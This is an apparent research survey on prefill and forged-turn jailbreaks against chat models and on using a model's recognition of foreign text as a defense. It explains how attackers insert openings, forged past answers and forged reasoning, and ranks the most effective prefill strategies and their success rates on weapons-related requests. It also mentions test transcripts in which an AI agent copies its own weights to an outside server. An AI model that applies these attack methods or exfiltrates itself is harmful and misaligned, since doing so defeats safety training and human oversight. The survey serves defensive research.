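# Using a Model's Recognition of Foreign Text in Its Own Turn as a Jailbreak Defense

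## Prefilling, injected text and the proposed defense

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train chat models to answer questions as an assistant and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Most jailbreaks are in the user's part of the conversation, such as a role-play or a request in disguised wording. A smaller group uses the assistant's part. The attacker inserts text there as if the model had written it, and the model continues from it. The text can be as short as "Sure, here is".

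Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that models react differently to text someone else put in their turn than to text they generated themselves, and suggested that this difference could be used as a defense against jailbreaks.

### What the model has to go on

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

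In pretraining, developers train the model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. In post-training, they use example conversations, human preferences and scored tasks to make the model more likely to write what a good assistant would. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that post-training typically adjusts the probabilities of only the assistant's words, not the user's. This is one reason to suspect that a model might come to handle text in the assistant role differently from other text.

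The basic operation stays the same after this training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, explains that a chat is still a single sequence of tokens. The library takes a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. It joins them into one sequence, with special tokens marking where each message begins and ends. It usually adds the marker that opens an assistant turn at the end. Without that marker, the model may continue writing the user's message.

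This sequence, the transcript, is also the model's only record of what it said before. Answering a question does not change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so a program has to send the whole conversation again with every new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a page for developers, calls each request "independent and stateless" and shows how to write a past conversation by hand, using a knock-knock joke. The developer types the opening line, then the assistant's "Who's there?", then the user's "Orange." The model continues the joke from there, though it never said "Who's there?" Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise says, "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude."

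A model computes the same probabilities for the next token whether it generated the line "Who's there?" or a developer inserted it, because the tokens are the same. Programs that run models cache intermediate results to save time, but the tokens determine those results, apart from rounding errors, so the cache doesn't separately record who wrote what. If a model can tell its own words from foreign ones, it must do so from the words themselves and how they fit the rest of the transcript.

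### Fixing the first words of an answer

Write $x$ for the user's request and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ for the tokens of the answer. At step $t$ a model $M$ assigns probabilities to the next token given the request and the answer so far:

$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Normally the model has generated all of $y_{<t}$ itself. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define a prefill attack as one that overrides the first steps. The attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model draws its first token of its own at position $k+1$:

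$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The attacker leaves the request and the weights unchanged and only skips the first $k$ draws. Those draws matter because safety training often works by making a refusal very likely at $y_1$, right after a harmful request. Once "Sure, here is" is in place, the model is past that point and much less likely to refuse.

Ordinary uses of prefills rely on the same effect. Suppose a developer wants a product description turned into JSON, a format that other programs can read. A chat model might open with a friendly sentence, which would break the program that reads the output. To prevent this, an older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, has the developer start the answer with `{`, the character that begins a JSON record. Claude then continues with `"name": "SmartHome Mini", "size": "5 inches wide"` and so on to the closing brace, because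 a friendly sentence is unlikely to follow an opening brace.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, developers also used prefills to skip introductory phrases, continue interrupted answers, and insert reminders into very long conversations. Another use was "to steer around unnecessary refusals", which works the same way as the attack and differs only in the request.

Safety researchers also put foreign text in models' turns, so a good deal of it is there for legitimate reasons. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that start a model partway through some misbehavior to see whether it will continue. It also mentions "AI control" schemes, in which a trusted system edits or replaces the output of a model that its developers do not trust.

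### Three places where foreign text can enter

Text can be inserted at the start of the model's current answer, in an earlier answer, or in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues tried all three with a harmless question, whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. In their illustrations, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, picks indie games without inserted text, and the researchers inserted text that favored blockbusters.

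For the current answer, they wrote roughly the first 25 words and stopped mid-sentence, which makes this a prefill as defined by the formula above. The model starts generating partway through a sentence it didn't write, and has to either finish that sentence or abandon it.

For the earlier answer they forged a complete reply in favor of blockbusters, followed by a user message asking for one final choice. Here the model begins a new answer from its first token:

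$$y_1 \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}, x')$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the forged reply and $x'$ the follow-up. It still has its usual opportunity to refuse at the outset. What pulls it along is that the transcript shows it as having already taken a position. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) describes an attack built on this pull, in which the forged reply offers to go further into a sensitive subject and the user merely accepts.

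Reasoning is a newer way in. Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, in a separate block that the user may never see. In the notation of *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), a model's output is a pair $(y_{\text{cot}}, y_{\text{resp}})$, the chain of thought and the final response. The attacker supplies a fluent but faulty beginning $y_{\text{cot}}^{\text{pre}}$. The model adds the rest of the reasoning, $y_{\text{cot}}^{\text{gen}}$, and then the response:

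$$y = (y_{\text{cot}}^{\text{pre}} \,\|\, y_{\text{cot}}^{\text{gen}},\; y_{\text{resp}})$$

with $\|$ for joining two pieces of text end to end. Every word of the final response is then the model's own, and only the thinking behind it started elsewhere.

In Hugging Face's library, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model cannot reason inside it. Prefilling the chain of thought leaves the block open, so the model can continue reasoning at any length from a starting point the attacker chose.

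Researchers often use "prefill" for any text that someone else has put in the model's turn. It is clearer to call all such text "foreign text", and to use "prefill" only for foreign text at the start of the current answer and "injected turn" for a forged past answer or block of reasoning.

### Who runs the model

How much of this an attacker can do depends on where the model runs and what its interface accepts.

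Some companies that host models let customers write the start of an answer, called a prefill. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* manual describes a beta feature that forces the answer to begin with the customer's text, and a companion field that does the same for the reasoning. Anthropic accepts prefills for Claude 4.5 and earlier models that it has not retired, but using one turns off the model's separate reasoning. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that allowed this kind of foreign text on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

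In this setting the company still runs the model. It sees the prefill and could measure the probability the model assigns to each word, look at the model's internal activity, or block the request. The attacker sees the output and sometimes a little more. DeepSeek, for example, returns the log probability of each output token on request, along with up to 20 of the most likely candidates at that position.

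Other hosted models reject prefills but accept an editable history. From Claude 4.6 on, Anthropic's models return an error if the last message is an unfinished assistant turn, but still allow assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation, according to Anthropic's migration guidance for developers. An attacker can therefore still insert a forged past answer. Reasoning is harder to forge on these hosted models. OpenAI, for example, can give developers the model's reasoning in encrypted form to send back with the next request, which leaves them little to rewrite.

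People other than the developer can sometimes edit the history. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that put a chatbot on a website, typically for customer service. Eight of them, in use on about 8,000 sites, kept the conversation in the visitor's browser and did not check that what the browser sent back was genuine. Any visitor who knew how to alter a web request could forge the chatbot's earlier messages. Seven of the eight also let the visitor forge system messages, which carry the developer's instructions. The site owners' dashboards did not show either kind of forgery.

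The weakness disappears when the company stores the transcript itself. Microsoft gives its own Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT as examples, because someone typing into those products cannot edit the model's earlier answers. OpenAI and Anthropic also let developers keep transcripts on the company's servers, but this is optional, so a developer who wants to forge a history can choose not to.

When anyone can download a model's weights, an attacker can run the whole computation on their own hardware, so all three ways in are open. Hugging Face's library has a setting for prefilling the answer and, where a model's chat format allows it, the reasoning. Struppek and colleagues note that someone who runs a model locally can disable the filters a company would run around a hosted model. The attacker could also leave out a detector of foreign text if it is a separate program. A defense for downloadable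 models therefore has to be built into the weights, and the attacker can test against it in private for as long as they like.

### The proposal

Asvin G. and Lindsey propose the defense in one sentence of their discussion section, writing that a model's sensitivity to prefills "could serve as the basis for a defense" against jailbreaks of this kind. They reason that something inside the model already marks the text as foreign. Two findings support the proposal. A model is less certain of its next tokens after a prefill that departs from what it was about to write, and when the researchers asked a model whether someone had prefilled its answer, it often answered correctly.

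They only suggest the defense. Their prefills were harmless openings such as "Haggis is", placed after a request to think of any food and say why it is interesting. They ran some of the experiments on only one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose weights Meta has released, and they describe all the models they compared as well behind the best at the time. They did not study agents, which work through long tasks and whose transcripts mix the model's own words with files, search results and the output of other programs. They also see a drawback in the same sensitivity. If a model behaves differently after a prefill, then tests and training methods that use prefills do not show or shape its natural behavior.

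For the suggestion to work as a defense, four things have to be true. The sections that follow examine them in turn.

1. The model carries a signal that the text is foreign. Something measurable has to differ between text the model generated in this conversation and text that someone else put there, whether in its output probabilities, in its internal activity or in what it answers when asked.

2. Someone can read the signal with few false alarms. A false alarm here means calling the model's own text foreign, and a company that checks every conversation will be checking mostly genuine ones. There is a related difficulty that no improvement in accuracy removes. A detector that flags the developer's `{` is correct, since the brace is foreign, and yet nobody would want the request blocked.

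3. Reading the signal stops the harmful answer. A company can have a separate program cut the answer off. Where the model has to do the job itself, noticing may not be enough. Wang and colleagues for this reason measure two things separately: detection, where the model says on being asked that the text is not its own, and resistance, where its continuation turns away from where the text was leading, with or without comment.

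4. Attackers cannot cheaply remove the signal. "Sure, here is" was never written with a detector in mind. An attacker who knows about the defense can look for an opening that leads to the same place in words the model might well have chosen itself, and the question is how much that search costs and how much of the attack survives it.

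## What it means for text to be foreign to a model

So far, "foreign" has meant that someone other than the model put the text in the assistant turn. But people also call text foreign because the model would be unlikely to write it, or because it goes against the model's views. In a typical attack, all three are true. When "Sure, here is" follows a request for help with a chemical weapon, someone else typed it, the model would almost never have opened that way, and it normally refuses such requests. In other cases only some of the three are true, and whether a detector flags the text depends on which one it measures.

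### Provenance, probability and character

Provenance concerns where the tokens came from. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes one way for a program to draw each token from the model's probabilities. The program puts all tokens in a fixed order, generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1, and adds up the probabilities in that order, picking the token that takes the total past that number. Text is genuine by provenance if such a draw, using this model's probabilities in this conversation, picked every token, and foreign if not.

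The best evidence of provenance is a record made at the time, such as the company's own copy of the conversation or a signature on each answer. Sampling the text again can also help. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives customers a way to test whether a hosting company ran the model it advertised. The test uses the seed, a number that determines the whole series of pseudo-random numbers used in sampling. More than 98% of tokens were the same on a second run with the same seed, and rounding differences between machines explain the mismatches.

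Probability concerns how likely the model was to write the text at that point. The surprise of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 0.7 nats, and one with probability 1/1,000 has a surprise of 6.9. A low total probability does not make a passage foreign, because every long answer is improbable. If each of 200 tokens had probability 1/2, the whole answer would have a probability of about 1 in $10^{60}$. A better question is whether the text is more surprising than the model's own samples usually are. The surprise that the model expects at position $t$ is its entropy there:

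$$H_t = -\sum_v P_M(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln P_M(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the program samples directly from these probabilities, surprise and entropy are equal on average. The excess surprise of a text of $n$ tokens is therefore

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[-\ln P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - H_t\right]$$

Text is foreign by probability if $E$ is well above zero. This is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose the cutoff. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can compute $E$. Researchers call text on-policy if it comes from the model's own output distribution in that context, and off-policy otherwise.

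Text is foreign by character if it expresses a view, or carries out an act, that the model rejects when it answers the same request without inserted text. A researcher can test this by asking the same question many times in different words and checking whether the answer is stable. Text can be out of character even if its style matches the model's. For example, if the model reliably prefers indie games, an argument for blockbuster games is out of character even in the model's own voice.

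Character is the least exact of the three because models are inconsistent about what they reject as not their own. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 judged that an inserted preference for chewy gummies was not its own, because it has no taste experiences. But when asked to choose between a ceramic mug and a glass tumbler, it praised "the way it feels in your hands" in its genuine answer.

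### Seven hard cases

| Text in the assistant turn | Foreign by provenance? | Foreign by probability? | Foreign by character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's `{`, to get JSON | Yes | Often | No |
| The model's own answer, pasted into a new conversation with the same opening | Yes | No | No |
| The model's own text, written under a different system prompt | Yes | Usually | Depends on the prompt |
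| A sibling model's text | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| A genuine answer with one word changed | Yes, at that word | Yes, at that word | Depends on the word |
| A genuine but unlucky sample | No | Yes | Usually not |
| A genuine answer the model now regrets | No | No | Yes |

The pasted answer is foreign only because it came from a different conversation. The earlier answers that a program resends with every new message are genuine, because they go back to the same place in the same conversation.

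Text a model wrote can change greatly in probability when it is moved to a different prompt. Asvin G. and Lindsey took the opening "Haggis is" from Llama's answer to a request to describe haggis, where it was on-policy. The same opening was off-policy after a request to think of any food. On all eight topics they tried, moving the opening in this way made the model less certain of what came next.

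Text from sibling models is hard to tell apart. When Wang and colleagues tested self-recognition in Claude models using transcripts of coding tasks and chats, they left out text by other Claude models so as not to penalize a model for confusing near-identical sources. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an attacker can use a sibling's text, so the scores don't cover a case that a defense would face.

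Averaging surprise over a whole answer can hide a changed word. Suppose a 200-token answer has an average surprise of 0.3 nats per token, and someone replaces one token with another whose surprise is 10 nats. The average rises only to about 0.35, unless the words after it also become more surprising. A detector could check each token separately, but then it would also flag genuine answers in which the program happened to draw an unlikely word.

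The last case is common after jailbreaks in the user's message. A role-play may get a model to write something that it rejects one message later. The model still wrote all of that text, so a detector of foreign text should not flag it.

### What models go by when they claim a text

In most research on self-recognition, researchers show a model a passage in a user message, rather than in the assistant turn, and ask whether the model wrote it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes this ability as contested, and whether a model can do it depends partly on whose text it has to tell from its own.

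Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether a model recognizes its own style or only notices that two sets of texts differ. Their model could pick its own text over a human's. It also seemed able to pick its own text over other AI models' text, but it was partly relying on length, and most of this ability disappeared once the researchers cut all texts to the same length. The model's answers also had little to do with how probable the texts were, though in most comparisons it would have done better by choosing the more probable one.

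Larger models did no better in *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether they had written various texts. Only one text in ten was the model's own, so a model that always said no would score 90%. The models averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. They did about as well as chance when asked to choose the author from a list of all ten. On the longer texts, 98% of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often associated good writing with those two families.

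Wang and colleagues found a similar bias in transcripts of coding tasks, where some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned most of its own successful work.

Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, found much better recognition in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and evidence of what it recognizes. Post-training mainly shapes the Assistant, the character that answers when nobody has given the model another role. G. had the model summarize news articles in roles such as librarian, pirate and dragon, then asked it, with no role assigned, whether it had written each summary. Although the same weights had produced them all, the model gave an average probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries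 and 0.05 to the pirate's.

These claims do not reliably show who wrote the text. The model was also about as confident that it had written summaries by its base model, the version before post-training, as it was about its own. Probability affects the claims, since the model stopped claiming its own summaries when a very high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, had filled them with odd word choices. But probability is not the only factor, because the model denied writing famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, that it could predict almost word for word.

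A role's closeness to the Assistant was the best predictor of how often the Assistant claimed the role's text as its own. G. measured how far each role moved the model's internal activity from its state as the Assistant. Across 22 roles, this distance had a correlation of −0.88 with the rate of claims. The study covers one model and about 30 summaries per role, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

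The Assistant also mattered when the model judged texts while playing a role. Write $H_e$ for the model's average entropy on a text when it plays role $e$, and $H_{\text{Asst}}$ for its average entropy on the same text as the Assistant. For distinctive roles such as the pirate, the best predictor of a claim was the difference

$$\Delta H_A = H_{\text{Asst}} - H_e$$

The pirate tends to claim text as its own when the text is easier to predict in the pirate role than in the Assistant role. G. also tried 22 other roles as the point of comparison in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive roles, the Assistant was among the three best. G. suggests that the model compares "I wrote this in my current role" with "the Assistant wrote this", though he did not find a circuit that would do this. If he is right, a developer who gives a chatbot a colorful role also changes which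 texts it will claim as its own.

Lindsey (2026) ran an experiment closer to a prefill attack in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked Claude models what word came to mind as they read a sentence, and forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether they had meant to say it, the models typically called it an accident. Lindsey then took a pattern of internal activity associated with bread and added it while the model was processing the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 now called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Adding the pattern only after the forced answer had no similar effect. The word was foreign in every case, and the added pattern changed only whether the model appeared to have been about to say it. Lindsey argues that a model has to estimate how likely it was to say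 a word to tell its own words from inserted ones.

### Why the text cannot settle provenance

Call a detector $D$, and let it use the transcript, the model's weights and anything computed from them, including internal activity. If an inserted answer $\hat{y}$ is identical to a genuine answer $y$ to the same request $x$, then

$$\hat{y} = y \quad\Rightarrow\quad D(x, \hat{y}) = D(x, y)$$

apart from rounding errors or randomness in the detector. A detector that flags the pasted copy has to flag the original too. Better access to the model does not help, because the internal activity is the same in both cases. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about tests that compare a model's internal states with a record of them. Someone could write any text, run the model over it, and record states that match perfectly. A match shows that the model can process the text this way, but not that the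 model wrote it.

A defense that reads only the transcript therefore has to infer whether the model wrote a passage from how probable the passage is for that model, or how well it fits the model's character. This is reasonable against today's simple prefills, because a model that reliably refuses a request is unlikely to open with "Sure, here is". It fails if an attacker finds a harmful opening to which the model assigns high probability. It can also fail without an attacker. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared human summaries of news articles with summaries by several models. Ministral-3-8B-Instruct tended to predict the human summaries better than its own, so a detector that flags poorly predicted text would more often have flagged the model's summaries than the human ones.

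### Why foreign text is not always harmful

Even a perfect detector of foreign text would flag legitimate prefills, such as the developer's `{`. If one in 100 requests with a prefill were an attack, a company that blocked all foreign text would turn away 99 legitimate requests for every attack it stopped.

So the defense also has to judge whether the answer is harmful. The inserted text is often not enough to tell, since "Sure, here is" could also introduce a cake recipe. The judge has to look at the request and at what the model writes next. But if it can do that reliably, it could block the harmful answer whether or not any text was foreign. A foreign-text signal is most useful where judging harm is uncertain or takes a lot of compute. For example, it could select which conversations get a slower, more careful check.

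### Refusal without recognition

Harmful content also makes experiments hard to interpret. A model that abandons a harmful prefill may have recognized that the text was foreign, or it may have refused the content, as it would have if it had written the text itself.

Asking the model directly does not always resolve this. Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts in which an AI agent was already misbehaving, for example by copying its own weights to an outside server. Claude Opus 4.5 said the earlier messages were not its own in 88% of cases. This does not establish that Opus recognized the text as foreign, because a model that disowned all serious misconduct, including its own, would score just as well. The researchers had no transcripts of Opus itself misbehaving in these ways to compare against, because such behavior is difficult to elicit.

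The same researchers also found that Opus can reject inserted text without recognizing it as foreign. They inserted reasoning that argued for answers Opus would normally reject. Opus turned away from the inserted position 49% of the time on harmless preferences and 87% of the time on questions about ethics and seeking power. Between the first kind of question and the second, its accuracy at telling inserted from genuine text fell from 67% to 53%, where 50% is chance. When Opus objected explicitly, it either blamed the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. In one example, a forged earlier answer said it was immoral to wake a niece for school. Opus reversed the verdict and explained that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

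For this reason, Wang and colleagues based their main test on harmless preferences. A test of the jailbreak defense must include some harmful content, and it cannot compare identical words in identical contexts, since the model would respond to both in the same way. It can instead keep the harmful content fixed and vary how likely the model would be to produce the wording. If the model refuses more often when the wording is less like its own, something besides the content is contributing to the refusal.

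## What published attacks show

Researchers have published attacks with foreign text since at least 2023, mostly against models with no defense beyond ordinary safety training. Their results give a baseline for how often a model follows text that someone else wrote when nothing checks for it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate depends on who judges the answers and how many tries the attacker gets, and studies differ widely on both.

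### Early prefill attacks

In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (2023), Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues had a model without safety training write the start of each harmful answer, breaking off mid-sentence. They then gave these openings to chat models such as Meta's Llama 2 and used Llama Guard, a model that labels text as harmful or safe, to judge the answers. By Llama Guard's labels, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered none of 485 harmful requests without the attack and 66% with it. One of the researchers also checked answers by hand and put the rate with the attack at 91%. Llama Guard had apparently labeled some harmful answers safe because they contained phrases such as "I'm sorry".

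By the same hand count, an opening that only agreed to help worked for 35% of requests. The longer openings took about a second each to generate, while methods that use optimization to search for a harmful prompt could take an hour or two per request. But some of the answers were vague or wrong, and the researchers counted any harmful content as a success, even if the model backtracked afterwards.

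*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) shows the same weakness in hosted models. On Anthropic's Claude 2.1, a crafted prompt carried over from an attack on GPT-4 never worked, but a crafted prompt with a prefill worked for 100% or 80% of requests, depending on the judge. The prefill mattered less for Claude 3 Haiku, where a crafted prompt and system prompt reached 98% or 92% without one.

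### Why a few words are enough

Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that 96% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to 330 harmful requests started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*). Fu, Su and colleagues also report that first-token probabilities follow a highly consistent pattern when a model refuses (*Steering Away from Refusal*).

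To see what safety training had changed, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. They took harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured, at each position $k$, how far apart the two models' predictions were:

$$D_k = \sum_v P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \ln \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the models assign the same probabilities to every token $v$. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was underway, the chat model predicted the next words much as the base model did.

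The opening words of an answer can also make a model less likely to comply. Llama 2's base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows such words.

Qi and colleagues suggest that training can therefore take a shortcut, making a model look safe by raising the probability of a refusal at the start without changing much else. The usual training data does little to correct this, because people rarely write example answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Training on the model's own answers does not help much either, because a model that reliably refuses at the start almost never produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover. When the researchers supplied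 harmful beginnings themselves, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as they added more tokens.

A model trained this way gets little practice at abandoning harmful text in its own turn. Even if it internally marks the text as foreign, training has done little to make it refuse for that reason.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined small models' internal activity during the attack. When the response was prefilled with "Sure, here is", Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. A simple classifier applied to the model's activity at the end of the request still gave the harmful requests that the model answered an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The prefill could not have changed this activity, because the model processes text from left to right and the prefill comes after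 the request. The model therefore continued even though its internal activity contained information that the request was harmful.

Kwon then tested why the prefill affects the response so strongly. He blocked the early part of the response from drawing on the prefill through attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens. In a base model, this cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Since this model had no safety training to override, Kwon concludes that the prefill works mainly through ordinary text continuation. He is a single independent researcher and most of his models are small, though this result held in a model with 7 billion parameters. If he is right, a model can follow a prefill without mistaking it for its own words.

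### Fifty open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest study, testing 50 models with downloadable weights from six providers. Their main request set, ClearHarm, has 179 items, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote prefills using 23 strategies, with five variants of each, so every request had 115 prefills. None of the strategies imitated a particular model's habits.

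Two models judged the answers, and neither saw the prefills. The main results count an answer as harmful only if both judges did, and one of them had to rate it at least 0.8 out of 1 for how much it would help someone do harm. Write $S(r,a,v) = 1$ if variant $v$ of strategy $a$ succeeded on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ for the set of requests, the researchers report two rates:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{a,v} S(r,a,v)$$

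$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_v S(r,a,v)$$

The any-strategy rate measures how often an attacker succeeds when they try all 115 prefills on each request and need only one to work. The best-strategy rate assumes they try only the five variants of the single most effective strategy. As a baseline, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. This baseline is needed because answers vary between samples, and some models eventually give a harmful one without any attack.

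| Model | Any of 115 tries, no prefill | Any of 115 prefills | Best strategy, five prefills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B (0528) | 83% | 99% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 98% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 7% | 97% | 87% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 235B | 0.6% | 97% | 88% |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 235B | 2% | 84% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 0.6% | 75% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in the reasoning | 0.6% | 25% | 17% |

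The Qwen3-2507 Instruct row shows the effect of prefills most clearly. Without a prefill, this model gave a harmful answer to one request out of 179, even with 115 tries at each. With prefills, it gave harmful answers to 173. The DeepSeek-R1 result is weaker evidence of their effect, because that model was already answering most of the requests without them.

Larger models were no safer. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the any-strategy rate stayed between 95% and 99% from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, it rose with size, from 70% to 78% to 84%.

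The figures for reasoning models are less certain, because the judges often disagreed. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best-strategy rate was 88% according to one judge and 97% according to the other, but only 32% when both had to find the same answer harmful. Part of the difficulty is that, after a prefill in the reasoning, most of these models wrote harmful content there and then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted this as a successful attack, which is reasonable for a downloaded model, whose user can read everything. Harmful reasoning would matter less on a service that hides it.

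OpenAI's GPT-OSS usually refused during its reasoning. When the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block and prefilled the final answer instead, the rate at which at least one prefill strategy succeeded rose from 25% to at least 99%. The chance to reason clearly helped the model refuse, but this is not evidence that it recognized the prefill as foreign. Its refusals typically explained briefly why the request was not allowed, as they might have without a prefill.

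An uncensored version of Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote the prefills for 20 of the 23 strategies, and simple programs altered its text to make the other three. A model other than the target therefore wrote nearly all of the foreign text, with no attempt to match the target's style. The target probably also assigned most of these openings a low probability, at least if it almost never helped without a prefill, though the researchers did not measure this. Even so, most models followed at least some of the prefills on nearly every request.

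An attacker who has a model's weights can also alter them to remove refusals. Struppek and colleagues tested uncensored versions of three of the models, made in this way. Without prefills, these versions gave harmful answers to between 78% and 98% of the requests, with five tries at each. Even a perfect defense against prefills would therefore block only one of several ways around refusal in downloadable models.

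### Which openings worked

Success varied widely with the wording. A generic promise to help had an average success rate of 19.6% across six recent models, with five variants per request. Naming the task in the promise raised this to 47.1%. The three best strategies were a fake system message, an invented scholarly citation and the first line of a set of instructions, which averaged between 67% and 74%.

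A generic promise may have done worse because it leaves the model free to help with something safer. The fake system message was the most effective strategy, even though a chat model has little reason to write one in the middle of its answer. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that models tend not to continue text unlike their own.

Badly garbled prefills worked poorly as attacks. Struppek and colleagues tried reversing the letters in each word, splitting words with punctuation and inserting distracting characters such as emojis. The models may have recognized such strange text as foreign and stopped following it, or the garbling may have destroyed the meaning, so that the opening no longer committed the model to anything.

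The second explanation fits the other results better. The researchers also put prefills before answers to mathematics problems, where there was nothing to refuse. The Qwen3-Next models mostly kept their accuracy, and the losses came mainly from prefills that broke up the text. This suggests that garbling impairs the models in general. Two of the three worst strategies, the generic promise and a claim that the information was for a legitimate purpose, were perfectly readable; the third was reversed words. A better test would keep the meaning of an opening fixed and vary only the probability the model assigns to the wording.

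Small changes in a prefill's wording can also matter. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, tried three easily written prefills on each request and counted the request as answered if any of them worked. The success rates were 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B, up to 38% better than with the standard "Sure, here's" opening alone. Gemma's low rate shows that some small models are harder to attack than others, but only three prefills were tried, and others might have worked better on it.

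### Forged reasoning

In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) tested whether forged reasoning works without a prefilled answer. They sent 100 harmful requests to each of three hosted models. They had an older uncensored model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B, write a harmful plan for each request, then presented the plan as the target model's own reasoning. Only DeepSeek's service had a separate field for reasoning, so for the other two models they put a made-up reasoning block at the start of the answer.

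| Foreign text | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Generic opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Request-specific opening | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Forged reasoning alone | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged reasoning and generic opening | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Forged reasoning and request-specific opening | 97% | 76% | 0% |

Forged reasoning had almost no effect alone but a large effect when combined with an opening. Brůna and colleagues think this is because of where the foreign text ends. The forged reasoning ended with a complete sentence, which many continuations can follow, including a refusal, while the openings broke off mid-sentence, where a refusal is unlikely. They did not measure these probabilities, but the explanation fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training has the most effect at the start of an answer.

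The high success rates of prefills in the reasoning of open-weight models don't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies measured different things. Struppek and colleagues started the reasoning, let the model continue it, and counted harmful content in it. Brůna and colleagues supplied a whole plan and ended it with a sentence meant to discourage further reasoning.

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every version of the attack, though up to 8% of its answers contained some harmful content before it stopped. Brůna and colleagues say this resistance is consistent with an ability to notice prefills. But Haiku may have refused only because of the content, or because Anthropic had trained it against this kind of attack. The researchers did not ask it who had written the text.

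DeepSeek V4 Flash was also the judge in this study. One of the researchers rescored 100 of the answers by hand and gave the same rating in 92 cases.

### Lower rates on hosted models

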